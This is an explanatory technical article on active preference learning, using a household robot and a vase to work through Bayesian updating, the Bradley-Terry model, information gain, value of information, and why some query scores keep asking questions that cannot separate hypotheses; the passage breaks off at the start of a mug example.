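# Choosing Preference Questions When the Answers Cannot Tell Hypotheses Apart

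## How a learner picks its next question about someone's preferences

Active preference learning is a family of methods in which a machine learns what a person wants by asking them questions, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers. A household robot might show its owner two clips of itself clearing a table and ask which one to imitate. A booking assistant might ask whether a cheaper fare would make up for a layover. Researchers favour comparisons because most people can compare two options far more easily than they can write down what they want. But each comparison provides at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Since nobody will answer thousands of comparisons, the learner has to choose its questions well.

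A learner usually scores each question it could ask by how much it expects the answer to help, then asks the one with the highest score. One common score, information gain, measures how much the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty. Another, value of information, measures how much the answer should improve what the learner does next.

A learner can still keep asking questions when no answer would help. For example, a robot might know that its owner wants things carried carefully, but not whether the owner cares about a particular vase. If every question it can ask shows a room without the vase, no answer can reduce that uncertainty. A robot that keeps asking until it is sure will never stop. One that stops when no question can help will still not know whether the vase matters when it later comes across it. What the robot should do depends on what its scores measure.

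### Reward functions, hypotheses and Bayes' rule

A reward function gives each outcome or behaviour a number for how much the person wants it. In robotics, this number is often a weighted sum of features. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes each trajectory (the complete path of a robot's movement) by a short list of features and multiplies each one by a weight. Someone who minds breakages more than delays would give a large weight to distance from obstacles and a small one to speed. The robot already knows the features, so it only has to learn the weights to learn what the person wants.

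Each candidate reward function that the learner still considers possible is a hypothesis, and the learner keeps a probability for every one of them. A query is a question for the person, usually a choice between two or more options. The query set is everything the learner is able to ask. After each answer the learner revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(h | y, q) = P(y | q, h) · P(h) / P(y | q)

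Here h is a hypothesis, q the query and y the answer. The learner multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the chance that a person with that reward function would have given this answer. It then divides every product by the same total, P(y | q), so that the new probabilities sum to one. This shifts probability from hypotheses that made the answer unlikely to those that made it likely. The resulting posterior is the starting point for the next query.

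Repeating this update assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and the person's reward function, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) state in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. A person who gets bored, or who tries to stay consistent with an earlier answer, violates this assumption. They also have the robot watch some demonstrations before it asks anything, so that its initial probabilities are better than a blank guess. They argue that demonstrations should come first because a demonstration carries the same information whenever it arrives, whereas the robot can choose better queries the more it already knows.

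### The Bradley-Terry answer model

Bayes' rule needs the quantity P(y | q, h), the chance of each answer if a given hypothesis is true. The learner's assumption about this is its answer model. The usual choice is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two options A and B it reads

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(A) − R(B))))

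where R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options under the hypothesis, and β is a number, zero or larger, for how reliably the person picks the better one. Roboticists often call the same thing the Boltzmann model. With three or more options, the denominator simply gets a term for each.

At β = 1, the person picks an option that is better by 1 unit of reward 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 units 95% of the time. If two options are equally good, the person picks each half the time, whatever β is. At β = 0, the person answers at random. As β grows, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1, and researchers call answers in this limit noiseless. Under this model, people make mistakes most often when the options are close in reward.

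The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of how developers use human comparisons to train language models, conclude that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the probability of each answer unchanged, so no number of comparisons can detect the change. The ambiguity is harmless here because the best option stays the best.

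The formula is partly a convention, and researchers adjust it to suit the people they are asking. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, ask clinicians to compare outcomes of treatment for Parkinson's disease, and use the curve of the normal distribution instead of the exponential one. In *Asking Easy Questions*, the person may also press an "About Equal" button, and the model gives this answer its highest probability when the two options are close in reward. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own β. To represent a person who was not looking at a feature when answering, they set its β to zero, which drops the feature from the model.

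### A robot, a carrying style and a vase

The robot from the opening can serve as a worked example. It knows that its owner wants one of two carrying styles, fast or careful, and that a certain vase either matters to the owner or does not. That makes four hypotheses, and the robot begins by giving each a probability of 0.25. Every query in its query set shows a room without a vase. One of these, the carrying-style question, sets a clip of fast carrying beside a clip of careful carrying and asks the owner to choose. When the robot then goes to work in a room without a vase, the style that matches the owner's wish pays 1 and the other style pays 0. (What to do in a room that has the vase in it is a separate decision, with payoffs of its own.)

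If the owner's answers are noiseless, the reply "careful" rules out both hypotheses in which the owner wants speed. The remaining two then each have probability 0.5.

The owner might instead pick the clip they prefer only 90% of the time. The two styles differ by 1 unit of reward, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives this accuracy when β is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If the owner answers "careful", the robot multiplies the 0.25 probability of each careful hypothesis by 0.9, giving 0.225, and that of each fast one by 0.1, giving 0.025. It then divides by the sum of the four products, 0.5, to get 0.45 for each careful hypothesis and 0.05 for each fast one.

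| Hypothesis | Before asking | After a noiseless "careful" | After a 90% accurate "careful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, vase matters | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Careful, vase does not matter | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Fast, vase matters | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Fast, vase does not matter | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |

The robot has learned a good deal about carrying. On the vase it stands at even odds in every column, exactly where it began.

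### Information gain

The customary measure of uncertainty is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s for the theory of communication. If p stands for the probability of each hypothesis in turn, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Four equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 2 bits, because two perfect yes-or-no questions would single one out. Two equally likely hypotheses have 1 bit, and a hypothesis known to be true leaves 0 bits. Two hypotheses with uneven odds have between 0 and 1 bit, such as 0.469 bits for a 90 to 10 split.

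The idea of choosing what to observe by its effect on entropy comes from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took Shannon's work and built from it a score for experiments, and a query is an experiment on a person. The score is the expected fall in entropy from the state before the answer to the state after it:

information gain = H(hypothesis) − expected H(hypothesis given the answer)

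The score is an expected value because the learner has to score the query before it receives the answer. It computes the entropy that would remain after each possible answer, then averages these values, weighting each by the probability of that answer.

For the carrying-style question, the starting entropy is 2 bits. A noiseless answer leaves two equally likely hypotheses, which have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If answers are 90% accurate, the answer "careful" leaves two hypotheses with a posterior probability of 0.45 each and two with 0.05 each. The first pair contributes 1.037 bits of entropy and the second contributes 0.432, for a total of 1.469 bits. The answer "fast" swaps the two pairs' probabilities, so the entropy is the same. The expected gain is therefore 2 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits.

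There is another way to reach the same number. The joint uncertainty about hypothesis and answer together is the same whether one starts from the hypothesis and adds the answer, or starts from the answer and adds the hypothesis. Setting the two sums equal and rearranging gives

information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer given the hypothesis)

Either way of calculating it, statisticians call this quantity the mutual information between the answer and the hypothesis. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) also describes it as how much learning the hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the answer, which matches this version.

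H(answer) measures how unsure the learner is, before asking, about what the person will reply. The subtracted term, expected H(answer given the hypothesis), measures how unpredictable the reply would be even to someone who knew the person's reward function perfectly. This remaining unpredictability comes from randomness in the person's choices, so it teaches the learner nothing. In the example, the robot has no idea which clip the owner will choose, so H(answer) is 1 bit. If the owner answers without noise, the subtracted term is 0 and the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the owner is right 90% of the time, the subtracted term is 0.469 bits and the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, as before.

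Written this way, the score is high for a query whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can give without hesitation. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, where any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the right one. To split the range in half, the robot could ask its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The robot cannot predict the reply, so H(answer) is close to its maximum of 1 bit. But the owner cannot tell the two speeds apart either, so the reply would be close to a coin toss under any hypothesis, and subtracting that uncertainty leaves a score near zero. A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second would score much higher, but volume removal, the rule many roboticists used at the time, can select the near-identical pair instead.

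The answer-based form also takes far less computation. *Bayesian Active Clustering with Oracle Noise* (2026) studies a learner that sorts items into groups by asking whether two of them belong together. Ten items already allow 115,975 groupings, and with more items there are soon too many to sum an entropy over, but each question has only two possible answers, yes or no. The paper also assumes that every question has the same error rate, as in the 90% example. The wavering term is then the same for every question and drops out of the comparison, so the learner can simply ask the question whose answer it finds hardest to predict. This shortcut is unsafe under the Bradley-Terry model, because there the error rate changes with the options.

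In practice the hypotheses form a continuum of possible weights, and nobody can list them. Bıyık and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of M hypotheses from the posterior and compute

information gain ≈ (1/M) · Σ P(y | q, h) · log₂(P(y | q, h) / average P(y | q))

where the sum runs over every answer and every sampled hypothesis, and the average is the mean probability of that answer across the sample. The logarithm compares what one hypothesis predicts with what the sample as a whole predicts. The four hypotheses of the vase example can stand in for a sample of four. A careful hypothesis gives "careful" a probability of 0.9 and "fast" a probability of 0.1, and the average for both is 0.5. It contributes 0.9 · log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.2 = 0.763 − 0.232, or 0.531 bits. A fast hypothesis contributes the same, and so does the average over all four. In the 2019 simulations the robot ran this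 calculation over a pool of 500,000 ready-made queries and asked the best one.

An ideal learner would plan a whole series of questions, with each one depending on the earlier answers, but finding the best such series is computationally intractable in general. Most learners therefore follow a one-step rule, judging each question by its own answer and ignoring any that might follow. How far this rule falls short of the best series is less clear than it seemed in 2019, when Bıyık and colleagues offered a proof that it comes close. They dropped the guarantee in their 2020 journal article. The proof assumes that the gain from a question never rises as answers accumulate, but sometimes it does.

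In the vase example, with 90% accurate answers, the carrying-style question has an expected information gain of 0.531 bits at first. Suppose the owner says "careful" and the robot considers asking again, with an independent chance of error. The robot now expects to hear "careful" with probability 0.82, so the reply is more predictable and the expected gain falls to 0.211 bits. If the robot asks again and the owner says "fast", the two replies cancel. The robot returns to even odds on carrying style, and the expected gain from a third round is 0.531 bits again. The contradictory reply also left the robot more uncertain than before. Information gain is never negative when averaged over possible answers, but a particular answer can increase the learner's uncertainty.

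### Value of information

Lindley's 1956 abstract applies the measure to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. A robot holding a tray does have to make a decision, and a separate tradition covers that case. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which applies that tradition to assistants built on language models, credits it to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 article by Ronald Howard.

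The calculation starts from what the learner would do if it had to act at once. For each action the learner averages the reward over all hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and it takes the action with the highest average. Then it imagines asking the query. Each possible answer would lead to a new posterior, perhaps a different best action, and a new highest average. The value of information is the expected best utility after the answer minus the best utility now:

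value of information = Σ P(y | q) · max E(U | y, q) − max E(U)

U is the reward an action earns under a hypothesis, and E averages that reward over the hypotheses. Each "max" picks the best action, and the sum runs over the possible answers.

Before the robot asks anything, fast and careful carrying are equally likely to be right, so its best expected payoff is 0.5. With a noiseless reply, the robot learns which style to use and gets a payoff of 1, so the question is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the reply is only 90% accurate, following it gives an expected payoff of 0.9, and the question is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

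An error rate of one in ten cuts the information score by almost half (from 1 bit to 0.531) but the value score by only a fifth (from 0.5 to 0.4). The value falls less because the robot can choose the more likely style without being certain of its owner's taste, and a mostly reliable reply is good enough for that.

They also differ in units. If the reward for matching the owner's style were 10 instead of 1, the carrying-style question would still yield 1 bit when noiseless, but its value would rise from 0.5 to 5. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the assistant earns 1 for naming the right animal in one guessing game and 10 for naming the right disease in another. An assistant that counts only bits has no reason to put more effort into diagnosing the patient than into guessing the animal. Because value is in the same units as the reward, the assistant can also weigh it against the burden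 of answering the question.

Papers define "value of information" in slightly different ways. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the expected reward after the answer, without subtracting the reward the assistant could expect from acting now. The two are compared in a later step, so the decision is the same. The paper also adds the case where the user can correct the assistant after it has acted. Acting then provides information too, so the assistant has to weigh a question now against a correction later.

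Like information gain, the value of information is never negative under the learner's own model. The learner could always ignore the reply and do what it had planned, so a free question cannot lower its expected payoff. There is an upper limit as well. The value of perfect information is the improvement the learner could expect if someone simply revealed the true hypothesis:

value of perfect information = E(max U) − max E(U)

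The value of perfect information is E(max U), the expected utility when the learner sees the hypothesis before choosing an action, minus max E(U), the best expected utility when it must commit to one action for all hypotheses. The University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, an engineering course on decision-making, describes the source of this information as a clairvoyant who is always right. No query about the hypotheses can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer. For the robot in a room without a vase, that answer is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A noiseless carrying-style question is worth just as much, even though it yields only 1 bit and the clairvoyant would reveal 2, because the extra bit is about the vase and adds no utility in that room.

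José Bernardo connected the two traditions in 1979 by showing that information gain is the value of information when the learner's payoff is the amount of information in its final beliefs. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, cites this result as the later decision-theoretic justification for Lindley's score. Defining the payoff this way suits a scientist who will publish a probability distribution and leave others to act on it. It suits a robot less well, unless the robot does not yet know which decisions it will face and needs to be ready for all of them.

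### The criterion in current use

*Asking Easy Questions* brought information gain, a score already used in machine learning, to robots' preference queries in 2019. Giordani and colleagues point to a 2011 paper by Neil Houlsby and colleagues that applied the score to preferences under the name Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

This criterion is still standard. Merker and colleagues (October 2026) treat it as the established method and keep it unchanged, but they change the robot's starting probabilities to reflect uncertainty about features the owner's demonstrations had neglected. They also add an explanation to each query that tells the owner which features to look at, and the answer model takes this explanation into account. In simulation, the new starting probabilities outperformed the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study,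 the starting probabilities and the explanations each improved what the robot learned. Zhou and Biyik (September 2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, called the criterion the state of the art for reward functions with few parameters and worked out how to compute it for neural networks, which have far too many weights to sample directly.

Information gain is standard but not always the best choice. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (September 2026), a simulated learner needed 958 random queries to reduce its error rate in predicting preferences to 10%. It needed 563 queries when it chose them by information gain, and 413 when it used a rule that concentrates on the boundary between preferred and rejected outcomes. The paper's explanation is that information gain can draw the learner towards remote regions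 where its hypotheses disagree only because each extrapolates differently from sparse data.

In October, Giordani and colleagues described a learner that uses information gain to score each comparison by how much information the answer should give about whether a treatment is better for the patients in question. It does not try to learn the clinicians' preferences in full. They tested it on partly synthetic data on thirteen clinical outcomes from a group of Parkinson's patients. With the same number of questions, it estimated the treatment effect more accurately than the existing criteria did and led to better treatment choices.

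## What happens when every remaining hypothesis predicts the same answers

A score can rank questions even when none of them is worth asking. Suppose the household robot is certain that its owner wants careful carrying, and the two remaining hypotheses differ only on whether the vase matters. No question in the query set shows the vase, so the owner would answer every question the same way under both hypotheses.

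### Answer-equivalent hypotheses

Two hypotheses are answer-equivalent if they give every answer to every query in the query set the same probability:

P(y | q, h₁) = P(y | q, h₂) for every query q in the query set and every answer y

Hypotheses are answer-equivalent only if they assign the same probability to each possible answer. If one gives "careful" a probability of 90% and another gives it 80%, they are not answer-equivalent. A single reply will hardly separate them, but enough replies will tell them apart.

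Answer-equivalence also depends on the query set and the answer model, so changing either can create or remove it. One clip of a room with the vase in it would separate the robot's last two hypotheses. Sometimes a new kind of question can separate hypotheses when more questions of the old kind would not. Suppose two hypotheses agree on the best route through a house but disagree about which of two detours is worse. Asking the owner to show the best route cannot separate them, but asking which detour is worse can. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) use this idea in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, where a designer compares candidate reward functions and so reveals preferences between suboptimal behaviours.

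Comparisons of two options can fail to separate hypotheses when the answers come from several people. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves, none of them ideal, for people who disagree about which to use. Suppose half of one household ranks the shelves top, middle, bottom and the other half ranks them in reverse. In another household, all six possible orders are equally common. If a random member answers each question, every comparison of two shelves comes out 50/50 in both households, so no number of comparisons can tell the households apart. Asking members to rank all three shelves can, because the divided household gives only two of the six orders. Bıyık cites a theoretical result that such failures exist, and has the robot ask for rankings instead.

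Whether hypotheses are answer-equivalent depends just as much on the answer model. Suppose one hypothesis gives clips A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3. Both put the clips in the same order, so a person who answers without noise would answer every comparison the same way under either, and the hypotheses are answer-equivalent. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, they are not, because the person would pick B over A 73% of the time under the first hypothesis and 88% of the time under the second. If the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, that question has an information gain of only 0.026 bits, but the robot could ask it repeatedly. A person's mistakes therefore carry information about how strongly they prefer one thing to another, which could not be learned from perfectly reliable answers to these comparisons.

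*Comparing Comparisons* (2025) introduces a more direct way to learn strength of preference. People say which of two pairs of clips is easier to tell apart, then compare the clips in that pair. B and C should be easier to tell apart than A and B if B is worth 1, and harder if B is worth 2.

Making the answer model more flexible can also create answer-equivalence. If β is unknown, the answers cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences and a low β from one with weak preferences and a high β. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probability of each answer unchanged, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the rewards.

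### Why the odds never move

To compare two hypotheses after n answers, divide Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other. The total P(y | q) is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(h₁ | answers) / P(h₂ | answers) = P(h₁) / P(h₂) · Π P(yᵢ | qᵢ, h₁) / P(yᵢ | qᵢ, h₂)

The symbol Π means that the learner multiplies together one such ratio for each answer. If the hypotheses are answer-equivalent, every ratio equals 1, so the answers never change the odds.

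The probabilities can still change. When the owner answered "careful" without noise, the two careful hypotheses each rose from 0.25 to 0.5, because the answer supported them equally.

Learners can usually recover from a poor starting guess because evidence corrects it. Here the answers can't correct it, because every remaining hypothesis predicts the same ones. If a designer gives the vase a 1% chance of mattering, regardless of carrying style, the robot will still put that chance at 1% after ten thousand answers. The figure may look well supported by then, even though it is still the designer's original guess.

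Answer-equivalence sorts the hypotheses into groups. The robot's original four form two groups, careful and fast, with two vase hypotheses in each. Answers can shift probability from one group to the other but not within a group, and the entropy divides along the same line:

H(hypothesis) = H(group) + expected H(hypothesis given the group)

The robot's 2 bits of uncertainty consist of 1 bit about the group and 1 bit of residual uncertainty. Answers can provide only the bit about the group, so the residual bit would remain even if the robot asked every query in the query set any number of times.

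### Why zero information gain is permanent

If every query has an information gain of exactly zero, no answer can make a later query useful, provided that answers depend only on the hypothesis and the query.

The proof starts from the fact that information gain is the mutual information between the answer and the hypothesis, which is zero only if the two are independent. Every hypothesis that still has some probability must therefore give each answer the same probability, so P(y | q, h) = P(y | q). In other words, all the remaining hypotheses are answer-equivalent. Substituting this into Bayes' rule gives

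P(h | y, q) = P(y | q) · P(h) / P(y | q) = P(h)

The posterior stays the same whatever the person replies, so the learner scores the next query from the same probabilities and again finds an expected gain of zero. The same is true of every later query. Planning several questions ahead does not help either, because the expected gain from a series of questions is the sum of the expected gains at each step, which are all zero.

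The argument also applies to individual queries. If a query has zero gain now, all the remaining hypotheses predict the same answer to it. Later answers can only rule out hypotheses, so the learner can permanently discard that query.

A gain that is small but not zero can rise again. Starting from even odds, four "careful" replies at 90% accuracy reduce the expected gain of the carrying-style question to about 0.0004 bits, but later "fast" replies would increase it.

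### When the proof does not apply

Answering one question can change how a person answers the next. Bıyık gives the example of drivers who get stuck behind a slow car, grow impatient and make manoeuvres they would normally avoid. Two hypotheses about a passenger might predict the same answers while the passenger is calm and different ones once the passenger is impatient. Any single question to a calm passenger then has zero gain. But if a few clips of slow traffic make the passenger impatient, the next question can separate the hypotheses. Bıyık models a person as moving between moods, each with its own reward function. The robot asks several linked questions in a row, so that the mood one question produces can affect the answer to the next.

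The proof also fails if the hypotheses leave out something that affects the answers. Suppose the owner replies by pressing one of two buttons, and the robot does not know which button goes with which clip. The carrying-style question alone then has zero information gain about carrying style, and so does a question with an obvious answer, such as whether to drop the tray. Asking both reveals the carrying style, because the robot can use the obvious answer to work out which button is which.

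If the robot's hypotheses cover both the style and the buttons, the problem disappears, and each question has a gain of 1 bit when answers are noiseless. But some learners deliberately measure information gain about only some of their unknowns. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) gives a version of information gain that averages over "nuisance parameters", which are unknowns that affect the answers but do not interest the learner for their own sake. If every question has zero gain under this version, the learner cannot treat those zeros as final.

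The proof covers only the current query set. If the owner moves the vase into a room where the robot records its clips, the robot can ask new questions, and their scores might not be zero.

### Scores that stay high when no question can help

Uncertainty sampling picks the query whose answer is hardest for the learner to predict, as measured by the entropy H(answer). Information gain also subtracts a term for the person's own unpredictability.

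Volume removal scores a query by how much probability the learner expects the answer to remove. After an answer y, the learner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by P(y | q, h). Before it divides by the total, these products add up to P(y | q), so the answer appears to have removed 1 − P(y | q). Averaging over the possible answers gives

volume removal = Σ P(y | q) · (1 − P(y | q)) = 1 − Σ P(y | q)²

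Volume removal is misleading here because it measures the lost weight before the remaining weights are divided by their total. If an answer halves the weight of every hypothesis, volume removal counts half the probability as gone. Dividing by the total then restores every hypothesis to its old probability, so the learner has ruled out nothing.

The robot knows its owner wants careful carrying, but two hypotheses about the vase remain. Both predict a 50/50 answer if the robot shows the same clip twice, and a 90/10 answer if it repeats the carrying-style question. For comparison, the last row of the table adds a noiseless question about the vase itself, which the robot cannot ask.

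| Query | Prediction of the two hypotheses | Answer entropy (bits) | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same clip twice | Both 50/50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The carrying-style question again | Both 90/10 | 0.469 | 0.18 | 0 |
| A noiseless question about the vase | Opposite answers | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Answer entropy and volume removal both give a pair of identical clips the highest score possible for a question with two answers, the same score they give a question that would identify the correct hypothesis. A robot that follows either rule will show its owner the same clip twice, and because the answer doesn't change its posterior, it will then do the same again.

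Setting a minimum answer entropy does not solve the problem, because a minimum high enough to exclude the useless question can also exclude informative ones. To stop the robot repeating the carrying-style question, the minimum would have to be above 0.469 bits. If 19 of 20 equally likely hypotheses predict one answer to a noiseless question and the last predicts the other, the answer entropy is only 0.286 bits, even though all of it is information about which hypothesis is correct.

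When every question has the same known error rate, as in the clustering problem described earlier, the learner can still safely rank questions by answer entropy. Subtracting the entropy of the errors then shows whether anything remains to learn. Houlsby and colleagues trace this use of answer entropy to problems like this, where all measurements are equally noisy. They cite demonstrations that it fails in classification, where the noise varies, because it keeps returning to the cases with the noisiest answers.

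When every remaining hypothesis predicts the same answers, every query has zero information gain, but a program may still ask one. Programs usually choose the next query with an argmax, which returns the item with the highest score even if all the scores are zero. That item may be the first on the list or one that a rounding error has pushed ahead of the rest. The program therefore also has to check the highest score itself. Bıyık and colleagues do this by subtracting a penalty for asking from each query's gain and stopping when even the best result is negative. If the penalty is zero, however, the best result is zero, and their procedure asks another question.

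### Disagreement between neural networks

According to Zhou and Biyik, ensemble disagreement is the most common score when a neural network represents the reward function. The learner trains several networks on the same answers and looks for a query on which their predictions differ. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) measures this disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of networks that predict the person will prefer option A. It peaks at 0.25 when the networks split evenly.

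Disagreement can also mean something more exact. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) explains that a Bayesian learner can measure it by the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about those parameters. This measure is zero once no question can help, although the members of an ensemble may still disagree.

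Counting votes is part of the problem because it ignores how confident each network is. Suppose half the networks give option A a 51% chance and the other half give it 49%. The vote is evenly split, so the disagreement is at its maximum of 0.25, but the information gain is only about 0.0003 bits. Two clips that the person likes equally can easily produce this pattern, so counting votes can lead the learner to ask the same nearly useless questions as volume removal.

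The other difficulty is that an ensemble only approximates a posterior. Shin and colleagues rely on different random seeds to make their networks diverse. The networks may then disagree because training led them to different solutions, and another answer from the person may not resolve the disagreement. They can also agree despite real uncertainty. If vases don't affect any network's predictions, the networks won't disagree about them, even though a question about vases would be useful.

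The experimental evidence on ensembles is mixed. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested two ways of using an ensemble to choose which human preference data to learn from. One method asked about the items on which the networks' predictions varied most, and the other picked a network at random and asked about the item to which that network gave the highest reward. Neither brought a significant improvement. On artificial data, where the researchers knew exactly how noisy the answers were, the ensemble's estimate of reducible uncertainty was only weakly correlated with the model's errors, even in the best case. Shin and colleagues had better results on simulated control tasks, where choosing queries by ensemble disagreement outperformed the alternatives they tried, including information gain estimated from the same kinds of networks. Disagreement may help to choose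 among useful questions in some settings, but neither study tested whether a learner can use it to tell that no useful questions are left.

### The case against volume removal

Houlsby and colleagues warned in 2011 against confusing a learner's uncertainty with noise in the answers. Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019 that this confusion badly affected volume removal, proving that the method always gives the highest possible score to a query with identical options.

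If a query has K possible answers, their probabilities add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when every answer has probability 1/K. That smallest sum is 1/K, so volume removal can never exceed 1 − 1/K. When all K options are identical, the person is equally likely to pick any of them, so the score reaches this limit, which is 0.5 for two copies of a clip and 0.75 for four. The same query has an information gain of zero, the lowest possible. Bıyık's thesis extends the information gain result to reward functions modelled by Gaussian processes, which can take more flexible shapes than a weighted sum of features.

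Yet robots had learned successfully with volume removal for years. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to weak search. The programs that looked for the highest-scoring query tended to get stuck on one that scored higher only than similar queries. Such queries were often informative, so a better search would have made the robot learn less.

An "About Equal" button keeps identical clips slightly below the maximum volume removal score. In the answer model that Bıyık and colleagues used, people shown identical clips press the button with probability 0.462 and choose each clip with probability 0.269. The query then scores 0.642, and the maximum for three answers is 0.667, but its answer still cannot help tell the hypotheses apart.

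They compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: steering an abstract moving system, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of weights to simulate users, then measured how closely the direction of the robot's inferred weights matched that of the true weights. The "About Equal" button greatly improved learning under volume removal, but the robot learned faster with information gain on all four tasks, whether or not the button was available.

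The simulated users also made fewer mistakes under information gain. Without the button, they gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal, depending on the task. The difference was largest in the early questions. But information gain was only slightly better than random questions on this measure, so a large part of the gap reflects how hard volume removal's questions were.

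The researchers then tested the rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about the simulated driving and tossing tasks, and twelve about a real Fetch robot, an arm on a wheeled base. For each task, a participant answered 15 queries chosen by each rule, mixed in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen each query. After every query, they rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

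Participants rated the information-gain queries as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal gave them several queries whose options they could not tell apart, while information gain rarely did. That difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing but not for the Fetch robot. After the two simulated tasks, participants compared the behaviour the robot had learned under each rule and significantly preferred the behaviour learned with information gain.

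The studies were small, and the researchers had participants rank the task's features first to make their answers more consistent. Less consistent people might benefit less. The robots also stopped after 15 queries per rule, probably with plenty still to learn. The experiments therefore show that volume removal wastes questions even while useful ones are available, but the evidence that it cannot detect when none are left is mathematical.

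### Different answers and different actions

Running out of useful questions is a problem only if the remaining uncertainty affects what the robot should do. Hypotheses are decision-equivalent if the same action is best under all of them. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out that families of reward parameters often lead to the same behaviour, so a question that separates them may bring little benefit.

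Hypotheses can be answer-equivalent without being decision-equivalent, and vice versa. Which equivalences hold can also change with the robot's situation. While the robot works in a room without the vase, its two remaining hypotheses call for the same action. When it enters the room with the vase, they may call for different actions, even though they still predict the same answers from the owner.

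| | The same action is best | Different actions are best |
|---|---|---|
| **Different answers to at least one query** | Asking provides information but cannot improve the decision. Example: whether the owner prefers careful carrying slightly or strongly. | Asking can improve the decision. Example: whether the owner wants fast or careful carrying. |
| **The same answers to every query** | Asking provides no information, and knowing the truth would not improve the decision. Example: whether the vase matters, while the robot is in a room without it. | Knowing the truth would improve the decision, but asking cannot reveal it. Example: whether the vase matters, once the robot is in the room with it. |

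## Questions that separate hypotheses but cannot change the decision

Suppose the household robot has learned that its owner prefers careful carrying to fast carrying, but not by how much. Careful carrying might be worth 1 unit of reward more, or 3 units more. If β = 1 and both hypotheses are equally likely, asking about carrying style again has an information gain of 0.072 bits, and ten to twenty replies would usually be enough to tell the hypotheses apart. But the robot should carry things carefully under either hypothesis, so no reply can change what it does, and the value of information is zero.

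A robot that ranks questions by information gain will ask a question that separates hypotheses but cannot change its decision whenever no other question is more informative. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that measure only the uncertainty that affects the decision.

### Decision-equivalent hypotheses

Write U(a, h) for the reward that action a earns if hypothesis h is true. The remaining hypotheses are decision-equivalent if there is an action a* for which

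U(a*, h) ≥ U(a, h) for every action a and every remaining hypothesis h

If one action, a*, is best under every hypothesis that still has some probability, the value of perfect information is zero. Learning the true hypothesis would not change the choice of a*, so no question has any value either. Conversely, if the value of perfect information is zero, the action with the highest average reward does as well, on average, as the best action under the true hypothesis. It cannot do better than the best action under any hypothesis, so it must do equally well under every hypothesis that still has some probability.

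Decision-equivalence depends only on which actions are available and what rewards they give, whereas answer-equivalence depends on the query set and the answer model. Adding a new kind of question therefore cannot change whether two hypotheses are decision-equivalent, but adding a new action can. For example, if the owner buys a padded trolley that is both fast and gentle, the robot no longer needs to know which carrying style the owner prefers.

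### The edge-cutting algorithm EC²

A learner that ignores decision-equivalence can waste many questions. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) give an extreme example in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, which a cupboard of mugs can illustrate. An owner has 100 mugs, and each is equally likely to be the favourite. The robot only has to decide whether to throw away a chipped mug, and it can ask whether any particular mug is the favourite. If answers are noiseless, one question about the chipped mug is enough.

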